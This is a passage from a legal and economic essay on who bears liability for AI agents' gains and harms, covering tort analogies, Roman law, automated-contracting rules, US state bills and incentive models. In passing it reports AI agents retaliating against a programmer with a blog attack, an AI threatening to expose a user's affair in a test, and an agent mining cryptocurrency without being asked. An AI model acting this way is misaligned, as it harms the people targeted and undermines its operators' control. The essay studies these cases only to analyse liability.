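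But tools also make agents useful. The security writer Dania Durnas, whom Shambaugh quotes in the AI Incident Database, says that removing OpenClaw's claws just gives you ChatGPT with extra steps. Marta's agent controls a bank account, an email address and a website. If those tools made an agent wild, nearly every useful business agent would be wild, and the category would no longer be limited to the unusual risks that justified it. A narrower list might work, covering, for example, agents that can move large sums or operate heavy machinery without approval.

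Test results could give an operator the knowledge that the scienter rule requires. Krook mentions an experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal a user's affair, and an Alibaba agent that started mining cryptocurrency during training without being asked. It is unclear whether an operator who has read about these cases knows that the agent on her own laptop is dangerous.

A report that the same model, with similar tools, attacked people who obstructed it should count as knowledge of the danger, like the yard owner's knowledge that horses rear. A report that some AI system once did something alarming should not count. If it did, every operator would be held to know that every agent might do anything, and the scienter rule would become the same as the wild-animal rule. Tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour fall in between, because they show what a model can do but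 not how often it would do it in a lamp shop.

Lord Scott's problem of the ignorant novice also applies to agents. The English requirement of actual knowledge would make a security engineer who has read the developer's test reports liable, but not a hobbyist who hasn't. The American "reason to know" standard suits agents better, since developers can show the test results to everyone who sets up an agent.

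### The agent as an employee

The main alternative to the animal analogy is to treat an agent as an employee. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer", an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The rule is partly meant to protect victims when the employee has no money. Lior thinks the rule suits AI particularly well because an AI system never has any money.

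She argues that the other analogies add nothing. Whether we call the system a pet, a tiger or a slave, we end up with a human in charge, a thing that cannot pay and a victim. She also objects that animals have lives and desires of their own, while people create AI systems purely to serve human ends. (Sheepdogs are an awkward case, since people bred them for a job.)

An employer isn't liable for everything an employee does. If a courier knocks down a pedestrian on his round, his employer is liable, but normally not if he borrows the van on his day off to rob a jeweller. Lior quotes the American Law Institute's test, which excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve "any purpose of the employer". In her view this limit disappears for AI, because a system built for one purpose and excessively loyal to its principal does not act outside that principal's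 purposes. The owner of an agent would therefore be liable for more than the employer of a person is.

MJ Rathbun fits Lior's description. It had been told to blog about its dealings with other programmers, and it used that blog to attack Shambaugh after he refused its code. A human employee who did the same would still have been doing the job, though badly. The Alibaba agent fits much less well. It mined cryptocurrency, which was not part of its task and did not advance it. That is the kind of independent conduct Lior believed AI systems were incapable of. Huberman's position is easier to defend because it keeps a limit, making whoever deploys a machine liable only for the torts it commits "in the course of deployment".

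Manipulation is also hard to classify. A clerk who falls for a caller's trick is still trying to do her job, unlike one who takes a bribe. An agent that obeys a stranger because it can't tell whose orders count is more like the tricked clerk, so its owner would probably have to pay.

The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee likes the analogy but would impose keeper liability on autonomous systems only in critical settings or where a failure is likely to hurt outsiders. He fears that wider liability would discourage useful applications. Lior replies that nobody can draw that line reliably, because a system whose reasoning is opaque may hurt outsiders in any setting.

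An operator has more control over an AI agent than an employer has over an employee. The operator can read everything the agent writes, rewrite its character and delete it, none of which an employer can do to an employee. The agent MJ Rathbun argued the opposite in a comment that the AI Incident Database reproduces. It claimed that a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions.

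### Can an agent commit a wrong?

The employee analogy is incomplete because an employer's liability is normally derivative, meaning that the employer answers only for a tort the employee has committed. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty, so there seems to be no tort for its owner to answer for.

Lior accepts this and concludes that the owner's liability is primary, because the agent has no liability for the owner to inherit. The injured person will hardly care, but the owner may, since some insurance policies cover vicarious liability and exclude primary liability. The answer also removes the test the analogy was supposed to supply, which was whether the agent's conduct was wrongful. Without that test, the owner pays either for all the harm the agent does, which is strict keeper liability again, or for some of it, in which case we still need a way to decide which harm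 counts.

Huberman takes the harder route of treating the machine as a wrongdoer. He would create a new legal category, an agent that can act in law without being a person, and judge its conduct as though it had beliefs and aims. A court could then decide whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort. For MJ Rathbun, the court would decide whether the post would have been defamatory if a human programmer had written it, a kind of decision courts make regularly.

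This works well for wrongs that depend on outward conduct, such as careless driving or publishing a falsehood, but less well for fraud, which requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. If an agent told a customer that a flammable lamp was fireproof, a court would have to decide what it means for software to know that the lamp was not. A reasonable person may also be a poor model for a reasonable agent, because agents make mistakes that no person would make and avoid many that people make every day.

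### When the two analogies disagree

The choice of analogy could decide the case over the attack on Shambaugh. If MJ Rathbun was like an employee, the operator pays for the first attack, whatever the operator knew about the agent's character, but if it was like a tame animal, the operator may well owe nothing until the second. The employee analogy also fits a blog post more easily, because employers already answer for an employee's libels and frauds, while a rule about bites and property damage would have to be stretched.

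The results reverse when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose Marta's agent books a daytime delivery to a proper loading bay, as any sensible manager would, and a child chasing a ball runs into the pallet. Marta would owe nothing if the law treated the agent as her employee, because no employee would have committed a tort, but she would have to pay if the law treated it as a wild animal.

Employer liability and the wild-animal rule also differ when an agent acts for no purpose of its owner's. An employer may escape liability for a robbery by its courier on that ground, but a zoo can't escape liability for a tiger's attack on a visitor that way. If an agent meant to sell lamps instead broke into a hospital's computers to mine cryptocurrency, the hospital would have a stronger claim against the owner under the wild-animal rule.

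The employee analogy therefore suits most of what agents do now, which is to write, buy, sell and publish. Keeper liability becomes more attractive as agents begin to move heavy objects near people. If a delivery robot knocks someone down, a court applying strict keeper liability can order the keeper to pay without first deciding what counts as reasonable conduct for a robot.

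## Must whoever takes the gains also pay for the harms?

Suppose Marta's agent designs a bracket that earns her £20,000, and in the same month leaves the pallet that breaks the cyclist's wrist. Accession, if extended to agents, would give her the £20,000 because she owns the agent, and keeper liability would make her compensate the cyclist for the same reason. People who want owners to bear everything tend to see both rules as following from one principle, that whoever takes the gains must also pay for the harms. If that principle holds, Marta can't claim the bracket money without accepting liability for the cyclist's injury. But it may be a coincidence that both rules apply to the same person, in which case each needs its own justification.

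### An old maxim and two reasons for it

English lawyers quote the principle in Latin, *qui sentit commodum sentire debet et onus*, "whoever enjoys the benefit should also bear the burden". The Roman jurist Paul reversed it, writing that the advantages of a thing naturally go to the person who will suffer its disadvantages. Justinian's *Institutes* apply the idea to sales of land. Once the parties had agreed, the buyer had to pay the full price even if the house burned down before he moved in, but he also got any soil the river added to the bank in the meantime.

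The maxim pairs accession with risk, but only an owner's risk of losing their own property. The cyclist is an outsider, so extending the maxim to her requires a further reason.

One reason to say yes is fairness. In the 1890s, when factory machines were injuring workers who could not prove that anyone was at fault, the French jurists Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand argued that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for its accidents. The other reason is internalisation, meaning that an owner who collects the gains and also pays for the harms has to weigh one against the other.

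These reasons support different payments. Suppose a night delivery saved Marta £10 and caused £30,000 worth of injury. If she should pay because it is unfair to profit at a stranger's expense, it is hard to see why she owes more than the £10. Internalisation would require her to pay the whole £30,000, even if the agent had never earned her anything. Marta's customers also benefited from cheaper lamps and the courier from a fare, so the fairness argument applies to them too, though nobody proposes making them pay.

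English courts don't require a profit before they make one party pay for another's wrong. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a sack of rice on the catering manager's back. The UK Supreme Court held the ministry liable for the prisoner's carelessness, although it was not running a business.

Courts have also refused to apply the maxim to every benefit and burden in the same deed. In *Halsall v Brizell* (1957), a householder on a Liverpool estate could use its private roads only if he paid his share of their upkeep. In *Rhone v Stephens* (1994), part of a house's roof covered the cottage next door, and an earlier owner of the house had promised to keep that part watertight. The cottage's owners argued that the current owner of the house had to honour the promise because she enjoyed other rights under the same deed. The House of Lords disagreed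 because a burden must be relevant to the benefit, as paying for a road is relevant to driving on it. The Liverpool householder could also, at least in theory, avoid paying by giving up his right to use the roads.

By that standard, Marta should pay for the injury to the cyclist's wrist, because she saved money on night deliveries and could have had daytime ones instead. Her profit from the bracket is unrelated to the pallet, except that the same agent was responsible for both.

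### Honoré on owning things and causing things

Two essays by the legal philosopher Tony Honoré connect the rules on gains and harms more closely. *Ownership* (1961) lists eleven features that ownership normally has in a developed legal system. Most benefit the owner, such as the rights to use a thing, manage it and receive the income from it. But the list also includes a duty not to use the thing harmfully or let others do so, and the risk that creditors will take it. On this view, ownership normally includes burdens as well as benefits.

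However, a duty to prevent harm, which Marta could fulfil by supervising her agent properly, is much weaker than a duty to pay for harm that nobody could have prevented. Honoré also recognised that people can split up the features of ownership. Under a trust, for example, one person manages the property and another enjoys the income.

*Responsibility and Luck* (1988) is about conduct rather than property. We credit people for good results even when luck helped, as when a striker's shot goes in off the post. Honoré argued that we should equally hold people responsible for bad results they neither intended nor could have avoided. He saw acting as a bet on how things will turn out, and thought the bet was fair because the same rule applies to everyone and people with ordinary abilities win more often than they lose. Someone who refused all responsibility for results would also have to give up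 the credit, and would have little left in their life to call their own.

This is a good reply to Matthias's complaint that it would be unfair to hold operators responsible for what they could not control. Marta placed a bet when she switched the agent on, and she would have accepted the winnings. But even if most of her bets pay off, one accident could cost more than her shop will ever earn.

Honoré also did not think that responsibility for an outcome was enough to justify strict liability, since it sometimes calls only for an explanation or an apology. He thought the law needed a further reason to make someone pay without fault, such as an activity that carries a special risk. So Honoré, a leading defender of the symmetry between credit and responsibility, would still want to know how dangerous shop agents are before making Marta pay. The philosopher Stephen Perry objected to Honoré's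 account of responsibility itself, arguing that people are responsible only for outcomes they could have foreseen and avoided.

### Where the two rules come apart

Under accession, a farmer only has to show that the cow is hers to get the whole calf, even if she fed the cow poorly. The cyclist has to prove causation and that her injury is of a kind the law compensates. She may also have to show that it came from the right kind of risk, which is why the owner of the calm mare on the A3 owed nothing under the Animals Act. Even then, a court may reduce the award if Marta shows that the cyclist was riding without lights.

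There is a practical reason to treat gains and harms differently. Someone has to own a newborn calf, and giving it to the cow's owner is easy. But a loss has already fallen on someone, and moving it to someone else takes lawyers and a court. Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in *The Common Law* (1881) that losses should stay where they fall unless there is a particular reason to move them.

The person who gains may also have no control. If Marta's sister lends her £10,000 in return for a tenth of the profits, she gains from every lamp the agent sells, but she can't see its bookings or switch it off. Making her pay a tenth of the cyclist's damages would follow the maxim, but it wouldn't keep pallets off the pavement and might only make her reluctant to lend.

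Even an owner with full control of her agent doesn't receive all the good it does. Suppose that in one year the agent earns Marta £10,000 and causes £12,000 worth of injuries. Other shops also copy its lamp bracket, which prevents £4,000 worth of burns to their customers from falling lamps. Marta can't charge those customers, because the law rarely makes people pay for benefits they didn't ask for. An English judge gave the example in 1856 of a person whose shoes someone else has cleaned, and who can do nothing but put them on. If Marta has to pay for all the injuries, she loses £2,000 and shuts the agent down, even though it makes everyone taken together £2,000 better off.

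That doesn't prove Marta should pay less. If she paid only £8,000 of the £12,000, she would keep the agent but have less reason to prevent the injuries. A subsidy or prize for useful inventions would reward the invention of the bracket without reducing what Marta pays for accidents.

Limited companies are designed to let shareholders take the gains without bearing all the losses. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company in which he held nearly all the shares. When it failed, the liquidator tried to make him pay its debts, but in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) the House of Lords ruled that he didn't have to. If Marta's company owned the agent, she could receive all the profit as dividends, but the cyclist could normally claim only from the company, unless Marta had been careless herself. Legislatures allow this because people invest more readily when they risk only the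 money they put in.

Accession and keeper liability therefore both aim to make whoever decides about a thing bear the consequences. They work as one principle only when the same person makes the decisions, collects most of the benefits and has enough money to pay for the harms. An ordinary sole trader with a modest agent comes close to meeting these conditions.

### What Roman masters gained and owed

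Enslaved people in Rome ran shops, captained ships and lent money, so Roman lawyers had to decide who took the gains and who owed the debts from their dealings. With few exceptions, whatever a slave acquired belonged to the master at once, even if the master knew nothing about it. But a slave's promise did not originally bind the master. The jurist Gaius wrote that slaves can improve a master's position but not worsen it.

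This rule was the opposite of the maxim. It was also bad for business, since a merchant would be foolish to give credit to someone who could not make anybody legally liable for the debt. The praetors, magistrates who controlled access to the courts, gradually allowed creditors to sue masters. How much a creditor could recover depended on what the master had done.

Many Roman slaves managed a *peculium*, a fund that legally belonged to the master but that the slave used much like his own money. Suppose a slave named Stichus has a *peculium* of 10,000 sesterces, all of it goods in a shop. He owes his master 2,000 and buys 15,000 worth of oil on credit.

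| What the master had done | What the oil merchant could claim | Amount in sesterces |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed Stichus to have a fund | The value of the fund, minus what Stichus owed the master | 8,000 |
| Knew that Stichus was trading with the fund | A proportionate share of the stock, with the master's own claim ranking equally | About 8,800 |
| Put Stichus in charge of the shop, or authorised the purchase | The whole debt | 15,000 |

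The master could not defeat the claim by dishonestly emptying the fund. He also owed the value of anything from the deal that had benefited him. If 3,000 sesterces' worth of the oil had gone to light his house, the merchant could claim that amount as well as the value of the fund.

This last rule comes close to the maxim, but the rules in the table taken together do not. In all three cases, the master was entitled to everything Stichus acquired, but he owed more as his involvement increased from tolerating the trade to ordering it.

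For wrongs, the rule was noxal surrender. The master could either pay the damages or hand over the slave, so he could lose no more than the slave was worth. If Stichus was worth 2,000 sesterces and burned down a neighbour's barn, causing 6,000 in damage, the master would hand him over. Gaius explained that it would be unjust for a slave's wickedness to cost the master more than the slave himself. A master who had known about the wrong and could have prevented it had to pay in full.

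The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest law code, from about 450 BC, gave owners of animals a similar choice. In both cases liability passed with the wrongdoer to any new owner, so if someone bought Stichus before the neighbour sued, the buyer was liable instead of the seller.

### A Roman fund for software

Several lawyers have proposed borrowing from these rules. Andrew Katz compared trading software to Roman slaves in *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008). Ugo Pagallo, in *The Laws of Robots* (2013), suggested a "digital peculium", a fund to cover a machine's obligations. He wanted to keep owners from being ruined by their robots' decisions while giving the people who dealt with the robots some assurance of being paid.

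Marta might put £5,000 into such a fund and publish the limit. A lamp supplier could check the balance before accepting a large order and ask for payment in advance if it was too low. The cyclist can't protect herself this way, because she doesn't choose to deal with the agent and learns about the fund only after she falls. A cap is therefore much easier to defend for contracts than for accidents.

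Noxal surrender would work even worse. A master who handed over Stichus lost a valuable worker, but Marta could give the cyclist a copy of the agent's instructions and start another copy that afternoon. Letting her escape liability this way would effectively cap it at zero. Surrender makes slightly more sense for an expensive robot, which the victim could at least sell.

The *peculium* also depended on the slave being a person. Masters often let slaves buy their freedom with the money they had built up, which gave slaves a powerful reason to trade carefully. Software has no such incentive unless somebody builds an agent that cares about its balance. The surviving texts are mostly jurists' opinions about who could sue whom, and they don't show whether the caps made masters more careful or encouraged trade. Roman law shows that a legal system can give owners everything their property acquires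 without making them pay for everything it does, but not whether that is a good idea, and the Roman system harmed people whom nobody had any right to own.

### Contracts have two sides

Contract law pairs gains with losses more naturally, because a single deal creates both. If an order for lamps binds Marta, she gets the lamps and owes the price.

American law has long allowed software to make contracts. Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions" (reproduced in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 states have adopted the act, and it probably covers purchases by AI shopping agents. Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract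 to ordinary law, so it doesn't settle whether a buyer can get out of an order her agent placed by mistake.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed that problem in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. According to UNCITRAL's guide to the text (2025), the starting point is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of the system's output. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they have not agreed, the law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected.

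The guide interprets this as the person with the strongest link to the action, which seems similar to the prominent connection in accession. Benefit is one factor that may matter, along with who deployed the system, who controlled it, the nature of the contract and usual trade practice. So taking the gains counts towards attribution but doesn't decide it. UNCITRAL also separates attribution from liability. Article 7 identifies the person behind an action, and other law determines what that person owes.

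Article 7 attributes the order for 4,000 unwanted lamps to Marta. Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, might still release her from it. Under that article, the supplier can't rely on the order if Marta could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. A supplier who had sold her 40 lamps a month for two years should probably have called her to check. A new supplier with no idea of the shop's size could hold her to the order.

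Article 8 also treats good and bad surprises differently. Only the supplier loses the right to rely on an unexpected order, so Marta can wait to see whether it is profitable before objecting. If a film star is photographed beside one of the lamps and all 4,000 sell in a week, she will not object. A court could limit this waiting by requiring her to object promptly.

It can also be hard to decide what a party knew when both sides used software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange cut its trading software off from market prices, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the reversal broke the exchange's contract with B2C2, because B2C2's programmer had not known that anyone would trade at such prices by mistake. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what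 an honest trader would have thought on seeing the prices. The words "could reasonably be expected to have known" in article 8 leave room for Mance's approach.

A model law binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. The European Law Institute expects that to take time and is working with UNCITRAL on contract terms that businesses could adopt in the meantime, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

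### Ohio's two clauses

Some American bills address both the gains and the harms. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, marrying or running companies. Section 1357.05(B) would attribute all assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to whoever is responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Section 1357.06(A) would hold "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the system causes, directly or indirectly.

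The bill's two clauses name different people, though together they resemble the benefit-and-burden maxim. Suppose Marta moves her shop to Ohio and the bill becomes law. The agent's developers would have as good a claim to the bracket money as she does under the first clause, because they are responsible for the agent's development. Marta would be responsible for the cyclist's injury under the second, because she employed the agent. The developers would have to pay only if a defect caused the injury. If the Saturday student's request for more boxes led to the delivery at three in the morning, he might count as the "user who directed" the agent and have to pay for the accident, though he earns only his wages from the shop.

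The word "managed" is even odder. If a financial adviser used an agent to manage a pensioner's savings, the first clause, read literally, would attribute the savings to the adviser, which no court would accept. The clause makes more sense as a way to prevent AI systems from owning property than as a way to decide which person owns it.

It is also unclear whether the harm clause creates strict liability. "Responsibility" could mean a duty to pay for everything, including sales that a rival lamp shop lost to fair competition, since the bill doesn't define harm. But under section 1357.07 owners must maintain "proper oversight and control measures", and failing to do so "may constitute negligence". That section would add little if owners already had to pay without fault. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the official summary for legislators, describes the bill as holding users liable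 for harm, without explaining what happens to one who took every care. (Strohacker also notes that the bill defines "emergent properties", meaning unanticipated behaviour, and then never uses the term.)

In Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, Claggett says he wants courts to be clear that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the bill because it would stop a company from blaming its agent for the damage. TechNet, whose members include leading AI firms, calls the liability provisions "an existential risk" for developers and argues that product liability law already covers defective designs. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University replies that this law generally doesn't cover software because software is not tangible. Scott likes the bill but would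 exempt open-source developers. He also agrees with TechNet that the bill's definition of AI is too broad, since it would include spellcheckers.

A different objection concerns the bill's claims about sentience. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) contrasts them with legal definitions of death and intoxication, which rest on broad scientific agreement. The liability clauses don't need those claims, since a donkey's keeper can be liable when it kicks someone even though the donkey is sentient.

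A more fundamental criticism is that the agent itself might one day keep the gains and pay for the harms. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) cites an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them accountable. An agent that needed money or computing power to pursue its goals would have a reason to avoid fines. This arrangement resembles the *peculium*, except that the fund would belong to the agent. The article concedes that nobody yet knows whether such incentives would change an AI system's behaviour, and that personhood might let human owners escape liability. Personhood would also let a powerful system accumulate wealth, which is a strong reason for caution.

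The Ohio bill has made little progress. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three hearings, the last in November 2025. A year later, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* that the state would probably not pass any AI rules before the legislature's December deadline.

### Missouri's duty of oversight

Missouri's *House Bill No. 1769* uses nearly the same words as the Ohio bill and has the same mismatch between its clauses. It also requires owners to oversee any system that could reasonably be expected to affect "human welfare, property, or public safety". Marta's agent would qualify, since it spends money and has pallets delivered to a public street. But the bill as introduced doesn't explain what proper oversight is, so she would have to guess whether checking the bookings once a week was enough.

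A committee tried to answer that when it merged the bill with a similar one. The Missouri General Assembly's *House Committee Substitute for House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* lets developers and "deployers", the new name for owners, demonstrate proper oversight by following state standards based on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. Those who do avoid punitive damages and criminal responsibility for negligence, even gross negligence. They could still owe ordinary compensation, so Marta might have to pay for the cyclist's treatment but not a further sum as punishment.

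This rewards care, which the maxim alone doesn't. It also favours large firms, which can hire someone to follow a risk framework, over a woman who sells lamps. The drafting is careless in places. One sentence provides that wrongdoing by the developer shall not "impute liability to the developer", and presumably should have mentioned the deployer.

The committee approved the merged bill by 10 votes to 0. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769*, supporters at the hearing mostly worried that people would mistake AI for something human, and nobody spoke against the bill. The last action listed in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* is another favourable report, by 9 votes to 0, on March 30, 2026. The bill died when the session ended. Ungovr, a website on state law, attributes the failure of Missouri's broader AI bills to pressure from the Trump administration and fears of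 losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money. The Senate passed a separate AI bill on May 6, but FastDemocracy's *SB 1012* records that a House committee voted against it six days later.

### Half of the pair at a time

States have had more success passing one part of these bills, the ban on AI personhood. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed one, by AI Frontiers' count. Under such a ban, an agent can't own the bracket money or owe the cyclist damages, but the ban doesn't determine which human owns the money or owes the damages. In September a Kentucky legislator proposed a similar ban that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

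Arkansas's Act 927, in force since August 2025, has a rule about gains but none about harm. It gives generated content to "the person who provides the input or directive", or to that person's employer if the work was part of the job. AGORA's *Arkansas HB 1876* (2025) reproduces the text. In Arkansas, Marta would therefore own her agent's product descriptions because she gave the instructions, regardless of who owned the agent. The act may not help her much against a stranger who copies them, since copyright is a matter of federal law.

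Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. Marta could not defend herself in a Californian court by arguing that the agent chose the pavement by itself, but she could argue that nobody would have foreseen the choice, or that the courier should have known better. The section doesn't mention gains, so she would have the same defences if the agent had earned her nothing.

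## How does each rule change an owner's reasons to oversee an agent?

Liability rules affect how closely Marta watches her agent and whether she runs it at all, even before anyone gets hurt. Economists usually analyse such choices with a model developed by Steven Shavell. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) compared the two rules only by the incentives they create. He deliberately left out the cost of running courts, people's dislike of risk and the question of who deserves what.

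The model treats oversight as something an owner buys. Let *x* be the amount of oversight, *c*(*x*) its cost, *p*(*x*) the chance of a mishap with that much oversight, and *h* the harm that a mishap does to outsiders. The best amount of oversight is the one that minimises

*c*(*x*) + *p*(*x*)*h*.

More oversight raises the first term and lowers the second, so it is worth adding only while it prevents more harm than it costs.

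The following numbers are invented. Marta's agent earns her £100 a week, which for now is also the total value of its work to everyone, including her. A mishap, such as a pallet that crushes a parked bicycle, costs outsiders £500. Marta can leave the agent alone, spot-check its bookings or review every one.

| Oversight | Weekly cost | Chance of a mishap | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
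| None | £0 | 10% | £50 | £50 |
| Spot checks | £15 | 4% | £20 | £35 |
| Full review | £45 | 1% | £5 | £50 |

Spot checks are best because they cost £15 and prevent £30 of expected harm, whereas full review would cost another £30 and prevent only another £15. With spot checks, the agent's total net benefit to everyone is £65 a week.

### What Marta would choose

Marta compares only the costs that fall on her, and those depend on the rule.

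| Rule | No oversight costs her | Spot checks cost her | Full review costs her | Her choice | Outsiders bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accession alone | £0 | £15 | £45 | None | £50 |
| Strict liability | £50 | £35 | £50 | Spot checks | £0 |
| Negligence, with spot checks as reasonable care | £50 | £15 | £45 | Spot checks | £20 |
| Scienter, if checking gives her knowledge | £0 | £35 | £50 | None | £50 |

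Under accession alone, Marta keeps the £100 and owes outsiders nothing, so she doesn't check. She would start if spot checks raised her earnings by more than £15 a week, perhaps by catching lamps that the agent had priced too low. The farmer calls the vet for the same reason. But an owner who checks for her own benefit will look at prices, and may never notice where the pallets go. Accession protects outsiders only when the mistakes that hurt them also hurt the owner, or when she happens to find them while looking for mistakes that hurt her.

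Under strict liability, Marta's costs equal the total costs to everyone, so she chooses spot checks without a judge having to tell her they are the right amount of oversight.

Under negligence, the owner owes nothing if she takes the care the court considers reasonable, so she takes exactly that much. She oversees the agent as much as she would under strict liability, but outsiders bear the £20 of harm that spot checks don't prevent.

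*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) explains that a court applying strict liability only has to measure the harm, while a court applying negligence must also work out the best level of care and find out how much care the defendant took. Courts can't require care they can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror, so people tend to neglect it under a negligence rule. Under strict liability they have a reason to take that care, because they pay for the accidents that result from neglecting it.

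It is hard to observe how carefully someone oversees an agent. A log can show that Marta clicked "approve" on forty bookings, but not that she read them. If a court counts approvals as reasonable care, she can avoid liability under a negligence rule just by clicking. Under strict liability, approving the bookings without reading them would not protect her.

### The incentive not to look

The scienter rule makes keepers strictly liable only for dangers they knew about. Suppose it applied to agents, and Marta could discover her agent's habit of leaving pallets on pavements only by checking its bookings. She would pay £15 for the checks and become liable for the £20 of harm that remains, a total of £35. She owes nothing if she never checks, so she has a financial reason not to check.

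This advantage is temporary. With a 10% chance of a mishap each week, the first will come after ten weeks on average, and once the bicycle's owner complains, Marta knows about the habit. The American version of the rule also covers what a keeper had reason to know, which makes ignorance less useful.

Ordinary negligence law also gives a keeper a reason to check, since she may escape strict liability but still be negligent for failing to check. The strength of that reason depends on how often injured people can prove that she didn't check. Under negligence alone, ignoring the agent costs Marta £50 multiplied by their success rate, so she will check if they succeed more than 30% of the time. If checking also makes her strictly liable for the remaining £20, she will check only if they succeed more than 70% of the time.

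Adding the scienter rule to negligence can therefore harm the people it seems to protect. Suppose half of claims succeed. Under negligence alone, Marta checks, and outsiders bear £20 a week in losses. With the scienter rule added, she stops checking, and they bear £25 a week even after compensation.

A similar problem affects any precaution that courts ignore when they decide what care was reasonable. Shavell's example is research into safer technology. A firm that is liable only for negligence will do too little research if courts never ask whether it did enough. Testing an agent before giving it a bank account is research of this kind. The owner may also worry that an injured person's lawyer will read out bad test results in court.

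One proposed remedy is to reward owners for checking their agents. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses giving companies immunity from liability if they accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. In Marta's case, immunity would reduce what she pays if she checks from £35 to £15. Under the scienter rule she pays nothing if she stays ignorant, so she still would not check. Immunity works only if owners who refuse the audit are liable. Even then, outsiders would bear the remaining £20 of harm. Making every owner strictly liable would produce the same checks and also compensate the injured.

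### How much to use an agent

Marta also decides how much her agent does, which economists call her activity level. Suppose it earns £25 a week instead of £100. Under negligence, she spends £15 on spot checks and keeps £10, so she leaves the agent running. But it also causes £20 of expected harm to outsiders, so society as a whole is £10 worse off. Under strict liability, she would pay for that harm as well as the checks. The agent would then cost her £35 and earn only £25, so she would switch it off.

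In Shavell's example, a careful driver who is liable only for negligence will go for a drive on a whim, because the added danger to pedestrians costs him nothing. Similarly, when careful businesses owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, their prices don't include the cost of injuries and customers buy too much. People take too many taxis, for example.

The activity level matters more for agents than for cows, because an owner can start another copy of an agent in a minute. Suppose Marta's first agent brings in £100 a week, a second would add £60, a third £25 and a fourth £10. Under negligence she will run the three that bring in more than £15. Under strict liability she will run only the two that bring in more than £35, which is the right number.

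A court could in principle find it negligent to run the third agent at all. Shavell suggests that courts avoid such rulings because they are badly placed to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. A judge would have just as much trouble deciding how many agents a lamp shop needs.

He also uses the activity level to explain why the law is so strict about tigers. Keeping a tiger is unusual and dangerous, so the law can easily single it out, and there is good reason to discourage it. There is no reason to discourage the neighbours from going about their lives. While few shops have agents, one that sends pallets into the street is similar to a tiger. If every shop gets an agent, having one will no longer be unusual, but the cyclist riding home will still be doing something ordinary.

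### When the owner gets only part of the gain

As with the copied bracket, strict liability can stop an agent that is worth running if other people get much of the benefit. Suppose the agent's work is worth £100 a week in total, but Marta collects only £30 of it. Under strict liability she would pay £35 a week, so she would switch the agent off, and society would lose a net £65 a week. Under negligence she would pay £15 and keep it running.

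Negligence gives the better result here because Marta ignores both £70 of benefit to other people and £20 of harm to them, and these errors offset each other. If an agent is worth *V* and Marta collects a share *s* of that value, she will run it under strict liability when *sV* is more than £35, and under negligence when *sV* is more than £15. Society as a whole gains from running it whenever *V* is more than £35. Strict liability therefore stops exactly the agents that should not run if she collects all of the value, while negligence does so only if she collects 15/35 of it, or about 43%.

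An owner's profit can also exceed the value her agent adds. Suppose £75 of Marta's £100 comes from customers a rival would have served just as well at the same price. The agent then adds only £25 of value overall. Even under strict liability, she will run it because her £100 exceeds the £35 it costs her, but society as a whole will be £10 worse off.

Lawmakers therefore need to set ownership rules and liability rules together. If courts deny Marta a patent on her agent's inventions, strict liability will deter more owners from running worthwhile agents. If a legislature gives owners strong rights in everything their agents produce but makes them liable only for negligence, owners will run too many agents. Under a law like the Ohio bill, the developers might claim the gains while Marta would pay for the harm, so she would have little reason to run an agent at all.

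The owner's share of the gains has much less effect on how closely she watches an agent than on whether she runs it. Under strict liability, spot checks are the cheapest way to limit what she owes, whether she collects £100 or £40.

### Mistaken courts and careless victims

Judges may be wrong about how much care is reasonable. Suppose a court demands full review. Marta could comply for £45, or she could keep making spot checks and pay for every mishap, at a total cost of £35. She will choose the spot checks, even though they make her negligent. As Shavell notes, a standard this high in effect makes people strictly liable.

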